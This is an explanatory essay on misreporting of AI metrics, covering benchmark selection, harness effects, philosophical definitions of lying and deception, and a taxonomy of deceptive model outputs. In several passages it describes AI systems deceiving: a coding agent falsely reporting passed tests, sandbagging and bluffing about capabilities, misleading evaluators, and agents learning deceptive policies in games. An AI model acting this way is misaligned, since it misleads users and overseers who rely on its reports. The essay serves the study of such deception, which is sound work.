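# Misreporting of key metrics in competitive AI settings: definitions and kinds of deception

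## What a key metric is, who reports it and who relies on it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence publish figures about their models, such as the share of test problems a model solves, how often it refuses dangerous requests, what it cost to train and how much revenue it brings in. Rivals, customers, investors, outside evaluators and regulators act on these figures, but most have no easy way to check them. A key metric is a figure that others base a decision on. The reporter is whoever states it, and the audience is whoever relies on it. Misreporting means stating, framing or withholding a key metric so that the audience ends up with a wrong value. Some misreporting is deception and some is honest error, and the line between them depends partly on how the figures are produced.

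### Benchmarks, leaderboards, harnesses and system cards

Most capability figures come from benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission, defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric that a research community takes to represent a task and uses to compare models. The test data pair each input with the desired output and should be separate from the model's training data. The metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score, usually a single number. For instance, a coding benchmark might contain 500 bugs from real software projects and score a model by the share it fixes.

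A leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Some leaderboards need no answer key. LMArena asks people to compare pairs of responses from different models and turns their verdicts into an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. Somebody still has to decide what each rating represents. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), an economic study of how markets respond to model releases, matches each release to its LMArena rating and uses the highest rating when a release came in several versions.

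A model needs little software around it to answer a quiz, but to repair a program over a hundred steps it needs software that shows it the files, carries out its commands and stops it when time runs out. This software is called a harness, or often a scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures: one selects what the model sees, another executes its actions and updates the state of the task, and the last ends the run. Under this definition, an agent is a model together with a harness, and the score measures how the two perform together.

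Published scores usually name only the model, though the harness it ran under can change the score considerably. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, report that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Under the standard harness, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another, so changing the harness moved one model's score by about twice the gap between the highest and lowest of the six. This is a position paper, and its thesis is limited to long tasks and models of similar strength. The effect also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how consistently different harnesses rank the same models, from 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing test, to 0.85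 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. The lower estimate is imprecise (its interval runs from almost zero to 0.58), but where agreement is that low, a ranking of models may largely reflect differences between harnesses. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, therefore asks that every score be reported with the model version, the harness, the available tools, and the rules on retries and time limits.

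A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what risks it found. Some developers call this document a model card. It is longer and more technical than the launch post, and far fewer people read it.

### From the test run to the decision

Suppose a developer has just finished a model. Its staff run the model on many benchmarks, some of them several times, and get more scores than most readers want. They choose some for the launch post and put others in the system card. Journalists repeat the most striking scores, leaderboard operators add the model to their tables, and within days the scores reach people who have never seen the benchmarks.

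Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, map what each party along this path can see. Developers see their own internal results and everyone's public ones. Customers see leaderboards and news coverage, and use scores as a proxy for abilities they cannot assess directly. Funders direct capital to high scorers. Regulators do not observe a model's true capabilities or its users' satisfaction, and work from public scores, incident reports and the press. The map frames a simulation, so it is a set of reasoned assumptions rather than a survey of real firms. One assumption, meant to imitate how developers report in public, is that a published score never goes down.

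Buyers, investors and regulators rely on reported metrics. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's yearly AI Index, notes that organisations choosing a supplier often cannot see how it trained its model, so they judge it by observed performance and the supplier's own documentation. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, a classification that brings extra duties.

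### Four families of metric

Key metrics fall into four main types, which differ in how far outsiders can check them. The best evidence on this is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. However, only 9 indicators stayed the same and several others became stricter, so the fall doesn't reliably show that companies became more secretive.

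**Capability.** Twelve of the 13 companies publish capability results. Two of them, AI21 Labs and IBM, release the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests, and none discloses how far its training data overlap with the test data. An outsider with access to the model can still run a public benchmark on it, so capability is the easiest family of metrics to check. The check seldom settles a dispute, though, because a lower score may only reflect a different test harness. It is also not always clear who ran the original test. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services on 64 benchmarks, sorts its scores into those from developers, those from third-party leaderboards and those it cannot attribute. An overstated score helps the developer win customers and capital, and harms rivals and buyers. An understated score can also benefit the developer,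 for instance when a high score would bring the model under stricter rules.

**Safety.** Safety figures include the rate at which a model complies with harmful requests, its bias on standard tests, and its ability to help with an attack. The public can probe the released model but usually not the version without safeguards. Wan and colleagues found no company that lets outsiders reproduce its tests of those safeguards, and only some companies give third parties access before release. The range of tests can also be narrow. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 commercial releases up to March 2026, and every developer that assessed bias used BBQ, a set of questions that probes for social stereotypes, either alone or with one other bias benchmark. An overly favorable safety figure lets the developer release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions, while users and bystanders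 bear the risk.

**Compute and cost.** Outsiders can check almost nothing about a model's compute or cost. IBM and Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, are the only two of the 13 to disclose how much computation their final training run used or what the model cost. IBM put the total for one small model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching over training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for later training and experiments. A headline could therefore give the model's cost as either $2 million or $10 million. A low figure benefits a developer that wants to look efficient, and it can mislead rivals and investors who are deciding how much to spend.

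**Revenue and use.** An annualised revenue rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If the company is private, only its accountants, its auditors and any investors it allows to see its books can check the figure. User numbers are hardly easier to check. The companies averaged 25% on the index's indicators of usage data. An inflated figure benefits a company that is raising money and its existing shareholders, at the expense of investors who buy in at the higher price.

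### Two kinds of reporter and the reporting gap

In all these cases the metric is reported by a developer, which may be a firm, a laboratory or a state. AI systems also report key metrics. A coding agent does so when it finishes its work by saying that every test passes, as does a model that tells an evaluator how well it can do a task. In one mild case, Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for what six companies had disclosed. The agent found relevant information that the human team had missed, but it also returned material that only looked relevant, so a person had to check its findings before the team could use them.

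The same notation applies to both kinds of reporter. Let *m* be the true value of a quantity and *r* the value the reporter states. The reporting gap is *r* − *m*. For example, suppose a laboratory's model solves 70% of the tasks of a certain kind, but the laboratory reports 78% in its launch post. Then *m* = 70, *r* = 78, and the gap is 8 percentage points.

That 8-point gap can arise in many ways. A fault in the scoring script may count some failed tasks as solved without anyone noticing, or someone may copy the number from the wrong row. Chance alone can produce the gap if the test is short. On 100 independent tasks, a model with a true rate of 70% will solve 78 or more about one time in twenty. The laboratory may also have run the test repeatedly and kept the best result, or an executive may have asked for a number above a rival's 77%. There can also be no gap even though someone falsified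 the result. If an unlucky run comes out at 62% and an employee secretly adds 8 points, the laboratory publishes the true rate of 70%. The size of the gap shows how far off the figure is, but judging whether there was deception requires further facts about how the figure was produced.

*m* is harder to find than the example suggests, because it is the true value of whatever the audience takes the figure to describe. For a customer who will use Claude Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code, 55.4% is the right number and the gap is zero. If another customer is comparing models under the standard harness, the right number is 45.9%, so the same accurate figure leaves a gap of 9.5 points. Similarly, anyone who read IBM's "$2 million" as the whole cost of the model would underestimate it by $8 million.

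Dave and colleagues calculate a related but different quantity, the published score minus the satisfaction with the model among users whose needs best match the benchmark. In their simulation, this difference can be large even though every score is honest, because the tests give more weight to coding and reasoning than the users do. It becomes a reporting gap only if the audience reads the score as a promise of satisfaction, as some buyers presumably do.

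### How much the reporter chooses

Developers choose which figures to publish, and their choices often differ. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (May 2026), Baack, Buschek and Bohacek collected every benchmark that 11 major developers named in the announcements of 139 models released during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) were named by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) were named for only one model. The most widely used, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the tenth most frequent appeared in about a quarter. A buyer comparing two new models from their launch posts will often find few tests in common.

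Some of this variation is innocent, because the sample includes models that generate images, audio and video, for which coding tests are unsuitable, and because developers drop old benchmarks once every model does well on them. There is also some overlap. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) assembled a set of benchmarks that were each cited in the release reports of at least two of five recent models. But innocent explanations are weaker for how developers choose to label a test. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, yet only 53.7% of the releases presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

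Developers increasingly write the tests themselves. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly made and then used on its own model. Ten were by OpenAI, and more than half of the 36 dated from 2025. A new model may need a new test because it may do things that older tests do not cover. *VERA-MH* (2026), which introduces a mental-health benchmark, accepts this but warns that a developer who releases a model and a test together can use the test to signal that the model is superior. It adds that the model's top score may be partly due to access to the test during training.

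No benchmark in the collection dealt with safety or bias. Developers leave those results to the system cards, which the study excluded, so it supports claims about what they advertise, not what they test. Baack and colleagues also didn't rerun any of the tests. Even if every score in the 139 announcements is accurate, each developer still decided which results the audience saw first and under what name.

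## When a wrong figure is a deception

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed two families of definition that could settle whether a developer is deceiving anyone when it chooses which results to show first. Under the first, a reporter deceives only if they intend to mislead the audience. The second is based on effects, and a reporter deceives if their conduct regularly leaves people with false beliefs because it serves some purpose other than accuracy. Under both, ordinary fabrication counts as deception and ordinary accidents do not. The two can give different answers about selective reporting, carelessness, and organisations in which one person knows that another is publishing a wrong number.

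### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Philosophers distinguish lying from deceiving, though the two words are near synonyms in everyday speech. On the traditional definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by telling someone something she believes to be false, intending him to believe it. The statement itself can be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. Ibbieta lied, but he did not deceive them about where the man was. A statement can also be a lie even if nobody believes it.

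An act is deception only if the audience ends up with a false belief, but it doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she also went out with him last night. Philosophers call her reply a palter, a true statement used to plant a false belief.

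With reported figures too, someone can lie without deceiving readers about the thing he lied about. The employee who secretly raises an unlucky 62% to the model's true rate of 70% is in Ibbieta's position if he thought 62% was right. He lied about what the model can do, but his readers came to believe the truth about it. He still deceived them about what the test run showed. Whether he deceived them therefore depends on which proposition is in question, as well as on the number.

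Philosophers disagree about whether deceiving has to be intentional. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, in their 1977 article "The Intent to Deceive", allow that a person can deceive inadvertently. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. If deceiving can be inadvertent, Steffi has deceived Paul. Thomas Carson, in his 2010 book *Lying and Deception*, uses "mislead" for causing a false belief, intentionally or not, and "deceive" only for doing so intentionally. A developer that publishes an accurate score from its own harness, without realising that readers will assume the standard one, is in much the same position as Steffi. In Carson's terms, it has misled its readers but not deceived them.

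On Carson's definition, *x* deceives *y* if *x* intentionally causes *y* to believe *p*, *p* is false, and *x* does not believe *p*. An older definition also required *x* to believe that *p* is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Michael deceived her on Carson's definition but not on the older one, because he never believed that the bridge was dangerous. Many people who pass on a revenue figure or a user count similarly have no idea whether it is correct.

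Carson's definition of lying replaces the intention to deceive with a guarantee of truth. A person lies if she states something she thinks is false, or probably false, in a setting where she warrants it, meaning that she promises, openly or by implication, that it is true. A frightened witness who denies having seen a murder is lying on this account, even if he doesn't care whether the jury believes him. Two hardened negotiators who each expect the other to misstate his limits are not lying, because neither guarantees that what he says is true. A test result in a system card surely carries such a guarantee, while a slogan about "our smartest model yet" may not.

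Chisholm and Feehan hold that a person who asserts something invites the listener's trust. Carson objects that a notoriously dishonest person could then never lie to people he knows distrust him, but the encyclopedia entry replies that Carson's own definition seems to have the same consequence. Nobody could then lie about key metrics in an industry whose members all knew that nobody trusted its figures. That can't be right, since the distrust would not make the reporting any more honest.

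Withholding information is harder to judge than stating it. Carson thinks that keeping quiet can amount to deception where there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to speak. His example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money and does not mention it. James Edwin Mahon is not convinced. In his review of Carson's book, *Lying and Deception*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that even a clear expectation does not by itself show that the adviser intends the client to believe something false. The same dispute arises when a developer runs a test 20 times and mentions only one run. It is also doubtful that readers clearly expect the developer to disclose the others. Some researchers have asked for the rules on retries to accompany every score, but this is not yet a convention.

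Another of Carson's cases fits developers well because the speaker is sincere about the main claim. The speaker firmly believes it, knows of serious reasons to doubt it, and asserts it in a way that will make listeners think the evidence is strong and one-sided. Mahon agrees that this is attempted deception, though he would call it deception about the evidence rather than withholding. So a laboratory's staff may honestly think their model is the best available and still deceive readers about how well the tests support that belief.

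### A definition that a program can check

All of this relies on beliefs and intentions, which are hard to establish for people and harder for AI systems. Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli therefore defined both in terms of behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate those definitions in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* and apply them to two small games.

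The definition belongs to what they call structural causal games. These are diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and which contain three kinds of variable: chance events, decisions and payoffs. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that fixes what it does given what it can observe, and picks the policy with the highest expected payoff. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition when:

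1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about the proposition; and
3. S does not believe the proposition.

An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. This definition doesn't depend on the agent's inner life. An agent *intends* an outcome if it chose its policy for the sake of that outcome, meaning that if the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be content to switch to some other policy it could have chosen.

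In the war game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. S knows which it is and T does not. S either defends or retreats, T watches, and T then attacks or holds back. T earns 1 point for attacking a weak S or sparing a strong one, and nothing otherwise. S earns 2 points for escaping attack, plus 1 point for the action that suits it, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. That gives S these payoffs:

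| | T attacks | T holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Strong S defends | 1 | 3 |
| Strong S retreats | 0 | 2 |
| Weak S defends | 0 | 2 |
| Weak S retreats | 1 | 3 |

Suppose that T attacks only when S retreats. A strong S defends and gets 3. A weak S would rather retreat, but T would then attack and leave it with 1, while defending gets it 2. So S defends whatever its type. Since both types defend, the probability that S is strong is still 0.9 after T sees a defence, and T gets 0.9 on average by holding back and 0.1 by attacking. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so this pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

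Now take the one game in ten in which S is weak, and let the proposition be "S is strong".

- **T's belief.** T holds back, just as it would if it had seen that S was strong. If it had seen that S was weak, it would have attacked. So T believes that S is strong, and T is wrong.
- **S's intention.** The alternative is the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. If T were certain to hold back, a weak S would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending, so S would switch to the honest policy. S therefore defended in order to prevent the attack, and it intentionally caused T to hold back.
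- **S's belief.** S has seen that it is weak, and it does not believe that it is strong.

All three conditions hold, so S deceives T, though the stakes are modest. S averages 2.9 points a game instead of the 2.8 it would average if it played honestly against the same opponent, and T averages 0.9 instead of 1.

The game applies easily to key metrics. Let "strong" mean that a developer's model is better than its rival's, "defend" mean that the developer announces a high score, and "attack" mean that the customer buys from the rival. The customer benefits from trusting high scores because most of them are deserved, and this trust gives developers a reason to announce undeserved ones.

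The second game is even closer to reporting a figure. S knows a number, which is 0, 1 or 2, and names a number to T, who bets on what the true one is. Usually S gains when T bets correctly. One time in ten, S gains more if T bets on the next number up (or on 0, if the true number is 2). S then does best by naming that number, and T still does best by following S. Sahbane and colleagues trained agents on both games. Without safeguards, the agents learned the deceptive policy in each. With a monitor that checked every candidate policy against the three conditions and rejected the deceptive ones, they learned the best honest policy. A cruder safeguard removed S's influence on T's decision during training. It worked in the war game, but it left the agent with nothing to learn in the number game, because giving someone useful information also influences them.

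So a program can apply the definition, at least to games this small. The monitor went through every possible state of the game, which Sahbane and colleagues warn may be intractable for realistic problems. They also held T's policy fixed and limited each game to a single step.

Inferring belief from behaviour raises a further difficulty. In the war game, a strong S would defend no matter what it observed, so by the same test it does not believe that it is strong, even when it has just observed this. The test still doesn't class S as deceptive, because T's belief is then true. But suppose a developer would announce a record score whatever its tests showed, and a bug in its scoring script makes them show one. Everyone at the company sincerely believes the figure. If the announcement is the only behaviour examined, the company doesn't count as believing it, and a sincere mistake is classed as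 deception. Examining more behaviour would presumably fix this, for instance whether the company's own engineers rely on the model for the work in question.

### Definitions that look at effects

Another response to the problem of machine minds is to define deception without referring to the reporter's beliefs or intentions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive when it regularly causes others to form false beliefs as a way of promoting something other than the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating human text. The system does not need to aim to produce false beliefs, or to have goals in the strict sense. The false beliefs must, however, be steadily connected to an outcome that the system's training or functioning promotes.

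In an appendix, Park and colleagues lean towards functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour. On some versions of this view, current AI systems may well have beliefs. Other philosophers require more, such as internal representations that have meaning and causal effects. Some critics deny that language models understand anything and see only role-play or next-word prediction. Park and colleagues reply that the question of deception still arises on all these views, because a model can play an honest or a deceptive role, and its predictions can leave readers with true or false beliefs. Observers can tell these patterns apart without settling whether the model has beliefs.

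This is a good reason not to wait for the philosophy of mind, but it is less clear that the definition can stand entirely on its own. Park and colleagues write that, for managing risk, the relevant question is whether the behaviour would count as deceptive if a human engaged in it. People generally answer that question by asking what the human meant to do, so this test brings back some of the intention that the definition left out.

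The definition also applies differently when the reporter is a company. For an AI system, "an outcome other than the truth" separates a model that reports what it found from one that says what its user wants to hear. Nearly every company publishes figures partly to attract customers or investors, so nearly every company meets that half of the definition even if its figures are true. Whether a company's false figure counts as deception therefore depends mostly on whether the misreporting is "systematic".

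In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) broaden Park and colleagues' definition. They define deception as producing outputs that systematically create or sustain false beliefs, and they no longer require a further outcome. Their category therefore includes hallucination, in which a model fluently invents things such as references to articles that don't exist. They chose a broad definition because they want one vocabulary for problems that separate groups of researchers have studied under different names, and they leave the cause of a misleading output to be investigated afterwards. The drawback is that a recurring honest error also counts as deception. If the definition were applied to a company, it would cover an error in a script that the company runs on every new model.

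A third version narrows the category instead. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) borrows from biology, where an animal's signal is called deceptive if it gets the receiver to act to the signaller's advantage on a false assumption. The paper's definition has three conditions: the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain, the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes, and the receiver's belief differs from the signaller's. The paper says its definition avoids attributing intention, but the third condition still refers to what the signaller believes. That condition also compares the two beliefs with each other, not with the facts. If a developer believes that its model solves 62% of tasks, but convinces customers that it solves 70% and they buy it as a result, that would be deception even if 70% is correct.

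### Behavioural and strategic deception

Shi and colleagues' definition is broad, so they need a way to separate out the more troubling cases. They imagine a language model that falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a food supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model could produce the same sentence for any of three reasons. It may have lacked the information and produced something plausible. It may have had access to mixed or negative evidence but agreed with the user because its training had rewarded agreement. Or it may have had an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that a favourable belief about the supplement would serve.

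When a misleading output is a side effect of training, and nothing suggests that the model selected it to advance an objective, Shi and colleagues speak of behavioural deception. Strategic deception requires evidence of three things:

- the system pursues an objective;
- it represents, in some form, that misleading the recipient would advance the objective; and
- it selects the misleading output for that reason.

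Shi and colleagues ask only for functional evidence of these, so a finding of strategic deception does not commit anyone to a view about machine consciousness. Their account still defines deception by its effects, and uses something very like intention only to distinguish kinds of deception. They describe the two kinds as ends of a scale. A model may have a weak representation of a goal that influences its choice of words without amounting to a plan, and flattery of users could lie anywhere along the scale. An output's place on the scale depends on the best explanation of how the model produced it.

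A coding agent might finish a job and report that every test passed when two of them failed. If it wrote this only because such reports usually end that way, the deception is behavioural, and better training data or a different reward might fix it. If it registered that admitting the failures would mean more work or a lower score, and wrote the false report for that reason, the deception is strategic. Shi and colleagues argue that fixing strategic deception requires addressing the system's objectives and its awareness of its own situation. They also expect the two risks to grow differently, because behavioural deception is limited by what a model picks up in training, while strategic deception can become as sophisticated as the model itself.

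The three signs also apply to companies. A firm that is raising money has an objective. If its staff write in an internal message that investors will want to see a number above a rival's 77%, the firm has represented how a misleading figure would serve that objective. If it then picks its test run accordingly, it has selected the figure for that reason. A firm that drifts into flattering figures because each department passes on its best news seems closer to the behavioural end of the scale.

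### Five cases

Five versions of the earlier example, in which a laboratory reports 78% when the true rate is 70%, show how the definitions differ in practice. In the first, the cause is a scoring bug that nobody has noticed. In the second, the laboratory ran the test 20 times and published the best run without mentioning the other 19. In the third, it also published the best of 20 runs but disclosed the other 19. In the fourth, someone made the number up. In the fifth, an executive heard the number somewhere and repeats it to investors without caring whether it is true.

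The executive's conduct is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", which Carson explains in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* as indifference to the truth of what one is saying. A liar, by contrast, keeps track of the truth in order to steer people away from it.

The verdicts in the table are inferences from the wording of the definitions. The intention column follows Carson and the causal-game definition, and the effect column follows Park and colleagues.

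| Case | A lie? | Deception, if intention is required? | Deception, if effects decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed scoring bug | No | No. The laboratory believes the figure | No if it is isolated. Yes if bugs survive because they flatter |
| Best of 20, with the 20 concealed | No. The score is real | Yes, if the laboratory meant readers to take it as typical and did not think so itself | Yes, if this is its regular practice |
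| Best of 20, with the 20 disclosed | No | No, unless it placed the disclosure where readers would miss it, and did so for that reason | Usually no. Possibly yes if readers keep misreading the figure and the laboratory profits |
| Invented figure | Yes | Yes, if the audience believes it and it is false | Yes, though a single instance strains the word "systematic" |
| Figure repeated without caring | Doubtful. The executive does not think it false | Yes for Carson. No on the older definition, which requires a belief that the figure is false | Yes, if the habit persists because it pays |

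A single scoring bug is the easiest case, but a pattern of bugs is harder. Suppose a laboratory's staff investigate whenever a score is lower than they hoped and publish without rechecking whenever it is higher. They will fix the bugs that lower scores but miss those that raise them, so over a few years the laboratory's published figures will run high, even though everyone there believed them. If deception requires intention, none of these figures is a deception, because nobody meant to cause a false belief. Yet the figures regularly cause false beliefs, because the staff look for errors only when a score disappoints them. Park and colleagues' definition can capture this pattern, which is the best argument for an effect-based definition of corporate misreporting. It would still be unfair to call the staff deceivers, because their fault was carelessness in one direction, not an attempt to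 fool people.

In the concealed best-of-20 case, the published score is true, and a reader who checks the record of that run will find nothing wrong. If each run has a one-in-twenty chance of reaching 78% by luck, at least one of 20 independent runs will reach it about 64% of the time. The laboratory will say in its defence that it never claimed 78% was typical. Under an intention-based definition this defence may succeed, because the accuser has to show what the laboratory wanted readers to think. This repeats Mahon's objection about the tax adviser. Under an effect-based definition the defence is mostly irrelevant, provided the laboratory regularly reports scores this way and readers regularly draw the wrong conclusion.

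Once the laboratory discloses the 20 runs, intention-based definitions handle the case better. A reader who understands the disclosure has no false belief, so there is no deception on either account. But many readers won't see it, particularly if it is in a system card and the headline number is in the launch post. The laboratory may have expected this and not minded, without aiming to mislead anyone. Intention-based definitions allow for that difference, as most people would. On an effect-based definition, whether the laboratory was honest depends partly on how carefully other people read. Taken strictly, such a definition would make a developer with inattentive customers more deceptive than one with attentive customers, even if both had published exactly the same page.

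The invented figure exposes a weakness in effect-based definitions. An employee who makes up one number, once, has not produced false beliefs systematically in the ordinary sense of the word. Park and colleagues could reply that they contrast "systematic" with "coincidental", and that a number invented to close a sale is not coincidental. On that reading, the invented figure counts as deception, as it obviously should. But applying that reading requires asking why the employee invented the number, as intention-based definitions already do.

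For the careless executive who vouched for the bridge, the choice of definition within the intention family matters more than the choice of family. The older definition doesn't count his report as deception because he doesn't believe the figure is false, but Carson's does, as long as he meant the investors to believe it. The causal-game definition gives the same result as Carson's, because someone who would repeat a number whether or not it was true fails the behavioural test for believing it, and so meets the condition that the reporter does not believe the proposition.

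Chen and colleagues are more lenient here, because they treat the gains from bullshit as by-products and require deception to involve a stable, learned link between the false belief and the benefit. They test for this link by asking whether the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the sender, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what the receiver believes and does. By this standard, an executive who was careless once would be bullshitting rather than deceiving. Being careful about unflattering figures but careless about flattering ones would count as deception, so that asymmetry is what to look for in practice.

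### What a firm believes

This section has so far described the laboratory as if it had one mind, but real developers have hundreds or thousands of employees. Suppose an engineer knows the 78% was the best of 20 runs, while the spokesperson who announces it thinks it is an ordinary result. The spokesperson is sincere, so she has not lied or deceived anyone, and the engineer has made no public statement. If the company has deceived its customers, the company itself must not have believed what it told them, and it is not obvious what it means for a company not to believe something.

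The philosopher Jennifer Lackey holds that a group lies if it states something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive about it. This presupposes that groups have beliefs. As Dunn explains in his review of her 2021 book, *The Epistemology of Groups*, Lackey uses group lies to argue that they do: if the tobacco company Philip Morris lied about the safety of cigarettes, then a company can believe something.

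One popular theory holds that a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to let stand as its position. In a post for Oxford University Press, Lackey describes a philosophy department that settles on Jane Smith as the most qualified candidate for admission, although no member thinks she is. According to the theory, the department still believes it. Lackey considers group lies a decisive objection. The managers of a tobacco company can also agree on a position that none of them holds, and the theory would count their lie as the company's sincere belief. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Kent's *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*, Lackey extends the objection to group bullshit and attributes the problem to the standard theories' basing group belief on actions that members can perform at will. Under such theories, a developer could make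 any figure it reports sincere by having its members agree on it.

Lackey's alternative is that a group believes something only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it. These are, roughly, the members whose role gives them a say in the matter. This works well for the tobacco company, whose managers knew. It is harder to apply to the engineer and the spokesperson, because the verdict depends on who counts as an operative member, and the company itself assigns those roles. If the operative members are the executives who approved the announcement, and all of them thought that 78% was typical, then the company believed its own figure and did not lie. If they are the five people on the evaluation team, and four of them knew about the 20 runs, the company may have lied.

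*On group lies and lying to oneself*, a 2023 reply to Lackey's book, argues that her account as a whole may let groups escape the charge of lying, although she set out to hold them responsible. It adds that her view makes groups especially prone to a lack of self-knowledge. A developer could exploit this by keeping its evaluation team apart from the people who write its launch posts. Each group would be honest about what it knew, but customers would still get a wrong figure.

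The behavioural test doesn't require counting how many people in the company believed the figure. It depends on what the company would have done if its decision-makers had known what the engineer knew. If they would have corrected the figure, the company believed 78% was typical and made an honest mistake, or at worst a negligent one. If they would have published it anyway, the company did not believe it in the relevant sense, and the spokesperson's sincerity doesn't change that. There may be evidence of what they would have done, such as how the company responded the last time an engineer complained.

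The last case is a company that arranges not to know its figure is wrong. Its executives might well have corrected the figure if anyone had told them, so they made sure nobody would. The company counts here as believing what it published. But its executives chose to avoid hearing from the engineer, and an intention-based inquiry can examine why. An effect-based inquiry can examine whether the company's published figures are repeatedly too high.

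## How misreports are classified

A company or model that misreports a figure may have invented it, left out results that contradicted it, or published a true number in a way that readers were likely to misunderstand. Researchers have developed two classifications of this kind of conduct, one for what AI systems tell people and one for what people do when they test AI systems. Neither covers every kind of key metric, but they overlap enough to combine.

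### The grid of objects and mechanisms

In April 2026, Shi and colleagues published a grid for sorting the misleading outputs of language models. Each row is an object of deception, meaning something a model can mislead people about. There are seven:

- **World and system claims:** facts about the outside world.
- **Belief and uncertainty:** how sure the model is.
- **Reasoning and justification:** how it reached its answer.
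- **Attribution and provenance:** where its information came from.
- **Declared capabilities:** what it can and cannot do.
- **Future commitments:** what it will do.
- **Stated objectives:** what it is trying to achieve.

The last two apply only to strategic deception, because a model that pursues no objective cannot misstate one.

The columns list three mechanisms. Fabrication means producing false content, and is broader here than in ordinary speech because it includes hallucination. Omission means leaving out something true and relevant. Pragmatic distortion means saying something technically true that misleads through framing, emphasis or implication, as Mary did when she answered a question about Valentino by mentioning his illness.

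Shi and colleagues add the audience as a separate dimension. They distinguish users, evaluators and developers, with "developers" covering both the people and the training procedures that shape the model. A model may be honest with its users and still mislead its evaluators, so testing its honesty with one audience doesn't show whether it is honest with another. The grid leaves out investors, rivals and regulators because it covers text-producing models, not the companies that sell them.

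A model's statements about its own abilities belong in the row for declared capabilities. The row has six entries because each of the three mechanisms can work either as a by-product of training (behavioural deception) or in pursuit of an objective (strategic deception).

| Mechanism | By-product of training | In pursuit of an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Claims an ability or a tool it does not have | Claims too much (bluffing) or too little (sandbagging) |
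| Omission | Fails to mention a limitation | Conceals an ability or a limitation |
| Pragmatic distortion | Makes an accurate claim that misleads about how useful it is | Makes an accurate claim framed to mislead about its intentions |

In the middle column, fabrication includes a model claiming to have used a tool and reporting made-up results. A typical omission is answering a question about recent events without mentioning that the model's knowledge ends earlier. Shi and colleagues' example of pragmatic distortion is "I can help with medical questions", which may be true but still suggest that the model is more reliable than it is. They also cite an evaluation by Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut, who found that every model they tested was overconfident about its chances of success and grew more so as it worked through tasks with many steps.

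The row puts underclaiming only in the strategic column, which seems too narrow. A model that learned in training to say it cannot open web pages may keep saying so after its developer gives it a browser, and it need not be pursuing any objective. Whether sandbagging is always fabrication is also debatable. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers produces false content, but one that leaves the hard questions blank produces none and would fit better under omission.

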